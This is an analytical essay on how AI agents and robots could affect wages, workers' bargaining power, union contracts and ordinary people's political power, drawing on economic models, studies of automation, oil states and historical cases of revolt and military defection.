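Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The equation doesn't produce these figures. Scarce land and slowing technology are enough to explain the 100-year figure, but the 20-year figure requires a faster cause, such as agents multiplying before anyone can build the factories and railways to match. In Korinek and Suh's model, scarce resources could matter within decades. When minerals or other fixed resources account for 10% of output, wages peak after about 10 years even if automation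 continues at its traditional pace.

Wages below subsistence would not necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much richer even as their wages collapse, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. The three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate labour, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The conclusion also depends on who owns the machines, since a person with no investments would need support from someone else.

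### Physical work

These models assume that machines can do every task, but in late 2026 machines were much worse at physical work than at office work. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results from RoboDojo-RC, a test on real robots. The best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens. That would pay a person $20 an hour for nearly six hours. For most manual work, the computing-cost limit was therefore still far above what anyone earned.

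Playground, which runs a leaderboard of robot-control systems, measures progress by a system's odds of outscoring an older one on the same test. The leader's odds doubled every five months for two years, but every five weeks from September to November 2026. If the faster pace lasts a year, the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, taking roughly 3 minutes and costing $12 for each. At the slower pace, it would finish about a quarter. Three months is a very short period to project a year from, especially since most of the jump came from two models released eight days apart.

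Even $12 of tokens would cost as much as 36 minutes of a person's time at $20 an hour. If a person can do the same task in five minutes, robots wouldn't be worth using even if they could do nearly all of this work. If the price of that performance fell 13-fold in another year, as it has for mathematics and science, the tokens would cost about $1, compared with $1.67 for the person's five minutes. The robot itself would cost extra, and factories can't build robots as quickly as a data centre can start new copies of an agent. Manual workers probably have more time than bookkeepers, but these figures don't suggest that physical work is permanently safe.

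### Limits to what intelligence adds

If robots remain scarce, cheap agents can add only a limited amount to the economy. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides production into a physical part and an intelligence part, which includes everything people can do remotely. The two are complements. Better lesson plans help a school, for example, but it still needs classrooms and teachers who can manage a room of children.

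A simple example shows how output saturates. Let output be 1/(0.5/P + 0.5/I), where P is physical production and I is intelligence. Both start at 1, so output is 1. If intelligence grows tenfold, output rises to 1.82. If it grows a hundredfold, output rises to 1.98. Output can't exceed 2 unless physical production also grows.

In the model, workers move into physical work as AI takes over intelligence tasks. Wages rise at first because the economy is more productive, then fall as physical work becomes crowded. But if the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages keep rising and then level off some time after AI has replaced everyone doing intelligence tasks. Automation can lower wages in the model only if the share of people employed in intelligence work falls, so economists can watch for a fall in that share.

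Kording and Marinescu assume that physical work is much harder to automate, but the robot results of autumn 2026 make this less certain than when they wrote. The limit on output could also weaken if AI designs better factories and robots, because physical production would then grow along with intelligence. Still, their argument is a good reason to doubt that automating office work alone would make everyone rich or push all wages towards zero.

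### Work that people want a person to do

People may also prefer a human for some work that a machine could do equally well. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests and judges. In their model, a small share of such jobs can protect wages. Their simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, and at that level labour stays scarce if society reserves at least 18% of tasks for people. With 100 units of capital per unit of labour, 1% is enough. If society permanently reserved 5% of tasks, the simulations' values imply that wages would reach about 35 times their starting level once the capital stock had grown nearly eightyfold.

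This result depends on treating the human tasks as complements to everything else. People would have to want more human judging, preaching and performing as they grew richer, and accept no substitute. Restrepo regards much of this work as supplementary, in which case the economy could grow without it and its price would stay down. He also doubts that the preference for people is absolute, and asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. He thinks such a preference only increases the computing power needed to win the customer over.

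Both views probably fit some jobs. Many people would choose a better diagnosis over a human doctor, but football fans go to a match to watch people play. The bookkeeper has little reason to hope that her job is like the footballer's, because the plumbing supplier's owner may enjoy her company but pays her for accurate accounts.

### How long would human tasks last?

Korinek and Suh treat the pace of automation as given, but it may depend on the workers themselves. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) assume that AI gets better at a task by learning from data that people create by doing it. In their words, labour "trains its own replacement". When the bookkeeper corrects an agent's entry for the customer who subtracts the delivery charge, she leaves a record that could train the next agent to work without her.

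In the O-ring argument, workers benefit when their remaining tasks are indispensable. In this model, that result reverses in the long run. If tasks are complements, the economy needs a lot of whatever machines can't yet do, so people do more of it, and the data they generate speeds up its automation. Wages rise at first and then stagnate. If tasks are easier to substitute for one another, investment can keep flowing to tasks where data is already plentiful. Machines may then never take over the rest, and wages keep growing. But if data from one task also helps automate others, directly or through a chain of similar tasks, machines eventually do everything in either case.

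People could keep some tasks for a long time, however. With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks that people do shrinks ever more slowly, following a power law. For example, a share inversely proportional to time would fall from 10% in year 10 to 1% in year 100, whereas one that started at 100% and halved every year would fall below 0.1% by year 10. People keep the last tasks because using machines for them isn't yet worthwhile. When Farboodi and colleagues let capital grow in their model, output explodes but long-run wages still stagnate. These results assume that employers can record what their staff do and that AI developers can use the recordings, which may be difficult for knowledge that people never write down.

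Automation might also stall for lack of money. Workers' savings help pay for investment, so replacing workers could leave too little money to replace more of them. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when this limit no longer holds. At that point, which they call "automation breakaway", the savings that come from machines and agents are enough to pay for further automation.

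Suppose the economy earns 100 and has to invest 20 to keep automating. Workers receive 60 and save 10%, or 6. Owners of machines and agents receive 40 and save 40%, or 16, so the remaining 4 has to come from workers' savings. If automation shifts income so that owners receive 50, they save 20 and can fund the full investment themselves. This holds even if total income falls to 95, so automation can become self-financing without making the economy richer.

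Wages could still rise or fall after that point, because agents can complement the people who remain. In the model, a person keeps doing a job as long as at least one of its core tasks needs a human. As such jobs disappear, total labour income can shrink while average pay in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises. If total pay fell from 60 to 30 while the number of jobs fell from 100 to 40, average pay would rise by 25%. Wage statistics would show this increase because they count only people who have jobs.

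## Could workers lose bargaining power before they lose their jobs?

An agent can lower a worker's pay even if the employer never installs it, as long as the employer could. The plumbing supplier's bookkeeper, for example, could expect between $3,900 and $4,300 a month until an agent costing $4,000 a month lowered the upper limit to $4,000. If she and her employer settle on the midpoint, her pay falls from $4,100 to $3,950.

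### The bargaining formula

Economists often model pay negotiations with a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash:

wage = w₀ + b × (y − w₀ − f)

Here y is the value of what the worker produces, w₀ is her outside option, and f is what the employer would get without her. The expression in brackets is the surplus, or what the two gain by working together instead of parting. The worker gets her outside option plus a share b of the surplus, and the employer gets the rest. This wage maximises (wage − w₀)^b × (y − wage − f)^(1−b), the product of the two sides' gains, each weighted by bargaining strength.

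Suppose a worker produces 100, could earn 40 elsewhere and takes half the surplus. If the employer could get 20 without her, perhaps by sharing her work among colleagues, the surplus is 40 and she earns 60. The table shows what happens as agents improve the employer's alternative.

| Employer gets without her | Surplus | Her wage | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
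| 55 | 5 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

When the agent could bring in 55 (third row), the employer still prefers the worker, but her pay is 29% lower. She has lost 17.5 of the 20 she used to earn above her outside option. At 60 there is nothing left to share and the job ends, which costs her only the remaining 2.5.

Her outside option may fall too, because other employers can use the same agent. If it drops from 40 to 25 while the agent could bring in 55, her wage falls to 35. Because she will now accept less, she keeps her job for longer, until the agent can bring in 75. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes this feedback for a whole economy. Falling wages slow automation because employers save less by replacing people, but employment figures could look healthy while the people who keep their jobs earn little more than the machines would cost.

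### Evidence from earlier automation

*Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020) models the American economy to show how the option to automate can weaken workers' bargaining power. A firm with an unfilled position first learns how much it would cost to automate. If the cost is low enough, it buys a robot. Otherwise it advertises the job and bargains with the worker it finds, and the two sides split the surplus equally. If the talks fail, the firm may be able to automate the position later, so it can hold out for a lower wage. The effect is strongest in booms, when automation is most profitable and workers would normally win their largest raises.

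The US labour share fell from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018. The San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019) estimates that it would have fallen only to 59.5% if automation had stayed at its long-run average, so automation explains about half of the decline. In the paper's model, the option to automate also raised employment, because firms create more positions when they know that a robot could fill any that stay empty. If this is right, American workers lost bargaining power during those years while jobs became easier to find.

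The estimate is indirect, however, because Leduc and Liu fitted the model to data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity, with no data on robots. The estimated effect of automation could therefore include some of the effects of outsourcing or weaker unions, which also hold pay down.

Two other studies measured the threat more directly, with conflicting results on unions. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, compared American occupations using an index of how easily machines could do them. Pay was lower where the threat was greater, even without actual automation, and the effect was larger where unions were stronger. The formula predicts this larger effect, because a worker with a larger share of the surplus loses more when it shrinks. If the worker in the example took 80% of the surplus, her wage would fall from 72 to 44 instead of from 60 to 42.5.

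In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) studied German manufacturers from 1997 to 2018 and found that robots in a district had no significant overall effect on employers' power over pay. They increased it only for workers doing routine tasks in East German districts with weak unions. Strong unions may prevent employers from carrying out the threat to automate, in which case robots give employers no better alternative to agreeing on pay with their workers. But the increase appeared in only one of twelve combinations of region, union coverage and type of work. If the twelve tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result at the 5% significance level nearly half the time.

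Evidence about AI is weaker still. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) found that American wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in occupations more exposed to AI, with no clear effect on employment. A loss of bargaining power would produce this pattern, but the same occupations had also fallen behind between 2015 and 2019, by more than half as much, before ChatGPT existed. In the payroll records, weaker hiring of young people came with almost no change in base pay. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, though, so an effect on raises could take years to show.

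Fear of being replaced by AI can also discourage workers from asking for more. *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026) reports two Federal Reserve surveys of American household heads. The share worried about losing their job to AI rose from 5% in December 2024 to 10% a year later. Among people who felt strongly that AI had made them more productive, an estimated 14% said it had made them more likely to ask for a raise, compared with 3.1% of those who were neutral. The neutral group was also the most afraid of losing their jobs, at 21%. Fear can't be the whole explanation, because people who were sure that AI had not made them more productive had little fear but also rarely planned to ask for a raise. The 14% figure comes from a group that made up only 6% of the sample.

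### Competition and productivity

Competition between employers limits how far the threat of using an agent can hold down pay, because an employer who underpays should lose staff to its rivals. With enough competition, pay would follow marginal product and the threat would have no effect. Leduc and Liu find that the effect is weaker in a more competitive labour market. But changing jobs takes time and money, so workers accept less than they could in theory get elsewhere. Byambasuren estimates that the average worker at a German manufacturer receives 79 cents of each extra euro she brings in. Competition also protects workers less when every employer can rent the same agent. If any employer can make a profit of 55 with the agent and a worker produces 100, no employer will pay her more than 45.

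AI can also increase the total that the worker and her employer share. In the formula, the wage rises by b for each unit added to y and falls by b for each unit added to f. If an agent that could bring in 55 without the worker also raised her own output from 100 to 140, she would earn 62.5, slightly more than before the agent existed. If it raised her output only to 130, she would earn 57.5. She gains only if AI adds more to what she produces than to what her employer could get without her. Early agents probably met this condition in many jobs, because they were useful to a skilled person but performed very poorly alone. The more an agent can do without her, the less likely she is to gain.

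*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that further automation in the United States would lower the labour share but still raise average wages, though it accepts that inequality could grow and pay could fall in some sectors.

### Freelancers whose clients can use AI

Freelancers are the most likely to feel the threat first, because a client who wants to try AI can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used records from Ramp, the payments company, to track firms' spending on freelance marketplaces and AI providers. The marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *AI's First Substitution*. More than half of the firms that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped completely. The share going to AI providers rose from zero to nearly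 3%. That rise is almost six times as large as the fall in freelance spending, so most of the AI budget must have come from elsewhere. Some of the fall may also be unrelated to AI, since the comparison starts a year before ChatGPT was released.

Data from the freelance marketplace Upwork are more mixed. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, compared job postings with what people do in ChatGPT. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall, while video and animation, which few people used ChatGPT for, gained share. The share of postings moved in the direction expected if AI were replacing freelancers in 43 of 63 categories.

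The same study found that fixed budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than for other projects in the same category and month. For hourly work, clients offered rates only 1.5% higher, while freelancers worked 41% more hours. AI had increased demand for these freelancers' time without giving them much power to charge more for it.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, suggests why. A freelancer who secretly uses AI to finish a ten-hour job in four can still charge for ten. Once the client uses the same tools and knows how long the job takes, the price falls towards four hours' pay. Thirty interviews are too few to show how common this is. Reputation doesn't seem to offer much protection. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes research in which freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost contracts and earnings,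 and the top-rated ones fared no better than the rest.

### When a strike stops hurting

A union's strongest threat is to strike, and agents can weaken that threat long before they can do every job. Suppose a company takes in $100,000 a day and pays its staff $60,000. If a strike stops all work, the company loses $100,000 in revenue and saves $60,000 in wages, so it is $40,000 a day worse off. If agents can keep 40% of the revenue coming in at little cost, the company loses only $60,000 in revenue, which the saved wages offset. It can then hold out as long as the strikers can, even though agents are doing less than half of the work.

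The share of usual revenue that agents have to bring in during a strike depends on how much of it goes to wages. If wages take 80%, as they might at a translation agency, agents need to bring in only 20%, but if wages take 10%, they need to bring in 90%. A strike costs the company more than this calculation shows if customers leave for good. The calculation also assumes that the company can run its agents without the strikers, who may include the people who check the agents' work.

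Workers' bargaining power in a strike depends on how much revenue agents can preserve without them, and one task the agents can't take over can stop all of it. If agents can process an insurer's claims but only a licensed employee may approve them, a strike by the people who approve claims would stop every payment, while a strike by those who process them might not stop any.

### The people who hold the remaining tasks

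Automation can therefore increase the power of the few people whose work agents can't do. In the O-ring example, handing nine of ten tasks to agents raised what the firm would lose without its worker from $349 to $825. If her outside option is $100 and she takes half the surplus, her pay rises from about $225 to $463. If an agent can then do the tenth task badly, at a quality of 0.5, her pay drops to $254, still more than she earned before automation. Her job ends if the agent's quality on that task reaches 0.98.

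These figures assume the firm can't find anyone else to do the last task. If many people can do it, each is easy to replace, and they have power only if they act together. A small group is easier to organise but also cheap to satisfy. In a firm of 1,000 people on equal pay, doubling the pay of 20 indispensable ones costs as much as a 2% raise for everybody. The employer can settle with the 20, and the other 980 gain nothing unless the 20 are willing to strike for them.

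The AI boom has given some workers a stronger bargaining position. In September 2026, about 14,000 security officers who guard the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies authorised a strike, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They work for contractors such as Allied Universal, and their work has to be done in person. *UAW and Deere are set to clash amid AI sales boom* (Bomey, 2026) reports that union members at the machinery maker Deere had rejected a contract a month earlier, while AI was driving up sales of heavy equipment. Both groups evidently thought they could get more, though the votes don't show whether they were right.

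### What unions have won

A worker can lose her job if only her pay is protected. If a contract fixed the wage in the first example at 60, the employer would keep 40 by employing her and 55 by using the agent, so it would replace her. Industry-wide bargaining in Germany carries this risk because it mostly sets pay and leaves decisions about employment to the firm. Many unions therefore bargain over automation itself.

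American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. Their contract, ratified in February 2025, raises pay by about 62% over six years, rules out fully automated equipment, and ties some new semi-automated cranes to additional union jobs. A port is a nearly ideal place to strike because wages are small compared with the value of the cargo a stoppage holds up. Government pressure on the employers also helped.

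Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 to win a contract that barred studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. Studios also had to tell writers when material they received came from AI. Actors won a requirement that studios get their consent and pay them before making digital replicas of them. In 2025, video game performers also won the right to suspend consent during a strike, which directly protects their power to stop work because studios can't generate new performances from copies of the strikers.

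More recent agreements vary a lot in strength.

| Employer | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Tentative contract with a 12% raise and limits on AI | Lindsay |
| Kaiser Permanente | Workers get a say in decisions about AI | MIT Sloan |
| Solid State Books | AI may not replace or displace human labour | Labor Heritage Foundation |
| AIG | Talks stalled; the union feared job losses from an AI pilot | The Jerusalem Post |

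Reuters journalists voted overwhelmingly to authorise a strike before they got their deal in December 2026, according to Lindsay (2026), *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift*. The hospital group Kaiser Permanente's agreement, covered in MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, gives staff influence but not a veto. The strictest clause covers the smallest group, seven people at a Washington bookshop, for three years, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*. It probably cost the employer little, because agents can't shelve books. At the insurer AIG, where agents could do much more of the work, the union was still threatening action, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Labor dispute at AIG*.

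The dispute at the newspaper group McClatchy is about the Content Scaling Agent, which runs on Claude and rewrites reporters' articles for other formats and audiences. Phillips, in *WHAT WE'RE READING*, relays the story of a Tacoma reporter who found a colleague's feature republished in flat prose without his byline. Her union, the NewsGuild, made AI policy central to its contract campaign. The product still needs a reporter to write the first version, so a strike would eventually leave it with nothing new to rewrite.

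In the formula, a union contract that bans replacement keeps the employer's alternative at 20, even if an agent could provide 55. The ban expires with the contract, and the union then has to renew it at a time when a strike may hurt the employer much less. The ban also binds only one employer, which may lose business to a rival that uses agents freely. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union.

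### What the law protects

Labour law can slow the loss of bargaining power, but legislators wrote much of it with human replacements in mind. American employers may permanently replace workers who strike over pay, but must take back those who strike over an unfair labour practice, the kind of strike the security officers authorised. Canada has banned most replacement workers in federally regulated industries since 2025. Neither country's rule clearly stops an employer from giving agents more work during a strike. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, argues that workers need more power to counter employers as they adopt AI. Stronger bargaining rights would help workers most while employers still need their labour.

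The law also barely covers who owns the record of how people work, which employers may use to train agents. In an online experiment reported in *Labor as Capital*, workers who learned that monitoring data might train AI said they would document their work less and avoid monitoring more. They strongly favoured owning their data individually. The paper's model shows how individual ownership could backfire. If one bookkeeper's records are enough to train an agent, the first to sell gets paid, and every other bookkeeper loses bargaining power without receiving anything.

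## Would people lose political power if their labour were not needed?

Governments depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and keep hospitals and power stations running. If agents and robots could do all of this, most people would have little to withhold from the state. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy needing the whole population, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if that need disappears. He runs Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build such agents.

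The argument has five premises:

1. Rulers and other powerful people invest in the population and share power with it largely because they depend on its work, taxes and military service.
2. Agents and robots end that dependence.
3. Rulers then have less reason to invest in people or share power with them.
4. People also lose their means of resisting, because strikes, tax revolts and mutinies only hurt a state that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
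5. Nothing else that protects people, such as elections, courts, property or compassion, can make up for the loss.

If all five premises are true, most people would lose political power. The second is the full-replacement scenario, extended to soldiers and officials. The other four are claims about politics, and history provides some evidence on them.

### Who would hold power instead?

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI with oil. A rentier state gets most of its income from a natural resource instead of taxes on its people's work. Better schools bring such a state little extra revenue, so its rulers have little financial reason to build them. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments everywhere the same incentive, because they could live on taxes from AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the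 OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take a rise in the corporate share towards those levels as a sign that AI was starting to have this effect. They argue that AI could be worse than oil, because oil eventually runs out and still takes people to extract, but they don't think the outcome is inevitable.

Laine had already argued in an essay, later revised as a chapter of the series, that capital will by default matter more than ever once AI can replace labour. The essay is mostly about what money can buy, which today does not reliably include talent, because rich people struggle to recognise it and talented people often care about things besides pay. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX had exceptional staff and pulled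 far ahead. In the future Laine describes, anyone with enough chips could run copies of the best AI researcher. Wealth would then turn directly into results, and people born without it would lose the usual routes to power, such as founding a company or making a discovery. Laine accepts that governments might pay everyone a comfortable income, but he fears that whoever owned capital at the start would stay on top permanently.

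*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim. It argues that people keep the economy, culture and the state roughly in line with human interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly just by being necessary. The second influence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Culture is the least obvious example. An ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out as their communities fail, but if AI systems wrote, spread and responded to most of what circulates, it could thrive even while its human believers did badly.

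Losses in one area also cause losses in the others, even if no AI system seizes power. Companies that no longer pay wages can spend more on lobbying. Citizens who live on state payments instead of paying taxes depend on the government more than it depends on them.

The versions differ on who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine expect it to be the people who control AI and the state, while Kulveit and colleagues think it may eventually be nobody. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, disputes the second view. It argues that if people stop earning wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are also people. It adds that the few dozen people running the leading governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and would be few enough to make a deal with one another. The notes include a guess that a future in which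 everyone loses power, even though AI does what its developers want, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't.

One reply is that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. The example also fits the other side, since British kings lost their power to other people, who executed one of them. The notes are more convincing on this point. But most people would have little say in either future, and the poorest half of American households own only about 1% of the country's shares.

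### Does being needed protect people?

A ruler who needs people's work can bargain with them or force them, and will usually bargain only if they can leave, refuse or fight back. Medieval lords depended on peasants for nearly everything, and slave owners needed their slaves, but both treated their workers badly. When the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population in the 14th century, labour became scarce. In England wages rose and serfdom gradually disappeared, but in much of Eastern Europe lords later tied peasants more tightly to the land.

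Laine's essay makes the narrower claim that the interests of states and people have matched unusually well since the Industrial Revolution. A state that wanted to compete needed skilled workers, a prosperous middle class and enough freedom for science. This claim fits the history better, but it means that the protection is only about two centuries old and arose alongside many other changes.

The best-known theory of how ordinary people won the vote puts more weight on their ability to revolt than on their work. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson set it out in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). Suppose the poor can organise a revolt in only one year out of ten, perhaps after a lost war, and a successful revolution would bring them 30 a year from then on. The elite can pay them as much as 50 in a dangerous year but has no reason to pay in quiet years, so the payments average only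 5 a year and the poor do better by revolting. The elite can prevent this by giving them the vote, because voters who can tax the elite and get 35 every year have no reason to revolt.

Oddly, the theory implies that if eight years out of ten were dangerous, payments would average 40 and the elite could keep the peace without sharing power. Germany under Bismarck looks a little like this. It had a strong workers' movement and introduced health insurance and pensions in the 1880s, while the emperor and his ministers kept control of the government.

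There is decent evidence that fear of revolution helped extend the vote. Britain widened the vote in 1832 after months of riots, and Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote when revolutions had broken out elsewhere. But fear doesn't explain every case. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, though nobody there expected them to revolt.

If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, people could lose their jobs without losing political power, as long as they could still threaten a revolt. An automated army would matter more than the loss of jobs, because it could make revolt hopeless. The 30 a year that the poor could gain from a revolt would then fall to zero, and the elite would no longer have to offer them anything to prevent one.

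A country where people already vote is different, because somebody would have to take the vote away. In later work, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites try this when they would lose less from a coup than from the taxes voters impose. Full replacement of workers could change both amounts, because voters without wages would want to tax owners heavily and an automated army might reduce what elites would lose in a coup.

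Rights can also outlast the need that helped create them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes and soldiers. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, and today only about 0.4% of Americans serve full-time in the armed forces, but the rest have not lost the vote. However, the government still needed most of them as workers and taxpayers.

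Schools are weaker evidence for the argument than they seem. Kulveit and colleagues treat public education as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens, but Agustina Paglayan, whom they cite, argues that many governments expanded primary schools after internal conflicts to teach children to obey. On that account, rulers built schools because they feared the population, and they would have less reason to pay for schools if AI agents made the population harmless.

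### Can a state do without workers' taxes?

Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. It taxes pay at 35% and capital income at 20%, so it collects 21 from workers and 8 from owners. Now suppose agents double the country's income and cut the workers' share to 6%. At the same tax rates, the state collects 4.2 from workers and 37.6 from owners.

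| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Tax from workers | 21 | 4.2 |
| Tax from owners | 8 | 37.6 |
| Total revenue | 29 | 41.8 |
| Revenue as a share of income | 29% | 21% |
| Workers' share of revenue | 72% | 10% |

The government has more money than before and hardly needs its workers' taxes. But if the cost of public services rises with national income, the government needs 58 and is 16 short.

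*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the effects of automation in the European Union. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12%, but the deficit grows by nearly 1% of output, mostly because income moves from labour to capital, which governments tax at lower rates. The model leaves out job losses, which would make the deficit larger by reducing income tax and raising benefit payments.

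In the early stages, automation could make governments more anxious to keep people in work, because they would still depend on workers' taxes until they learned to tax AI companies and their owners effectively. Taxing them is harder than collecting oil money, since an oil field can't move abroad and often belongs to the state already.

The companies would also gain power over a government that relied on them for most of its revenue. Amodei already worries about this, noting that John D. Rockefeller's fortune equalled about 2% of American national income in the Gilded Age and that Elon Musk's, at roughly $700 billion in January 2026, was a larger share. He thinks the interests of technology companies and the US government are becoming too closely tied, as shown by the companies' reluctance to criticise the government and the government's hostility to regulating AI.

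### What oil has done to democracy

Oil states are the closest real test, because a few thousand workers can produce most of the government's income. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for differences in income, religion and past government. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale of democracy than it otherwise would have. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products, which take far more people to produce, did not. This is what one would expect if governments treat people better when they need people's labour.

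Ross's evidence on taxes is less helpful to Drago and Laine. If oil harms democracy because rulers don't need to tax people, accounting for taxes should remove most of oil's effect, but it removed only 17%. In a separate test, accounting for military spending removed about 6%. The effect of taxes also faded when Ross looked two or three years ahead. Oil may therefore protect rulers mostly in other ways, such as paying for jobs and favours that keep supporters loyal.

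Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't show what oil did to Saudi Arabia, which might have been a monarchy without it. So they compared each country with its own past, in some cases back to 1800. They found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries less democratic in the long run and, if anything, was associated with slightly more democracy. Ross also reported, in a footnote to his paper, that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used a method that compares each country only with itself.

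Later research mostly favours Ross. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) cites several newer studies that find the effect even when they compare each country with itself over time, and a combined analysis of 29 studies that also finds it. Ross dates the harm to the period after the 1970s, so a study that starts in 1800 would include many decades without the effect. Haber and Menaldo also suspected that bad government might lead countries to pump more oil, which would make oil look like the cause. The evidence suggests that bad government reduces oil production, because oil companies avoid investing in violent and undemocratic places.

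The finding that oil wealth hinders democracy applies mainly to dictatorships. Between 1960 and 2008, no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. Results for existing democracies are mixed, and some studies find that oil makes them more stable. Ross's 2001 estimates imply that an oil discovery worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. He saw no discernible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States. *Oil and Democracy in Russia* (Treisman, 2010) similarly finds that in countries with an established oil industry, even large increases in mineral income have only a minor effect on the political system.

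Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. In Ross's figures, its fuel exports were 13.5% of national income, a larger share than Iran's 12%. Yet it has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine reply that few countries could copy Norway, because it already had a stable democracy and an honest, capable civil service when it found oil. Their reply is a good reason to worry about dictatorships, but there is less reason to worry about Denmark or Canada, which also have stable democracies and honest, capable civil services.

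Norway has always needed its people's work, despite its oil wealth. About 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and people still staff its offices, hospitals and army. Norway is therefore good evidence that strong institutions can control a huge windfall while people still have economic leverage, but no country has tested whether they can do so once people have lost it.

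Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently dictators can treat people they don't need for revenue. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell by 94% between 1971 and 2010, from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell by only 59%, from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that oil-rich rulers become generous when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did when he came to power during a rebellion.

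### Soldiers who can refuse orders

Even a dictator with unlimited oil money needs people to guard the palace. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this restrains a government. If it does too much harm to the groups its soldiers and police come from, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders.

Governments have fallen because their security forces refused to suppress protests. In Petrograd in 1917, troops who had fired on crowds mutinied the next day, and the tsar abdicated within a week. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government and the security forces didn't shoot. The Berlin Wall fell a month later. In Beijing that year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the authorities replaced him, and other troops killed at least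 hundreds of people. One refusal is rarely enough, so it matters how many others also refuse.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied more than 300 campaigns against governments and foreign occupiers for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) and found that campaigns did much better when soldiers or police changed sides. Some of them probably changed sides because they saw that the campaign was already winning, so it is uncertain how much their defection helped.

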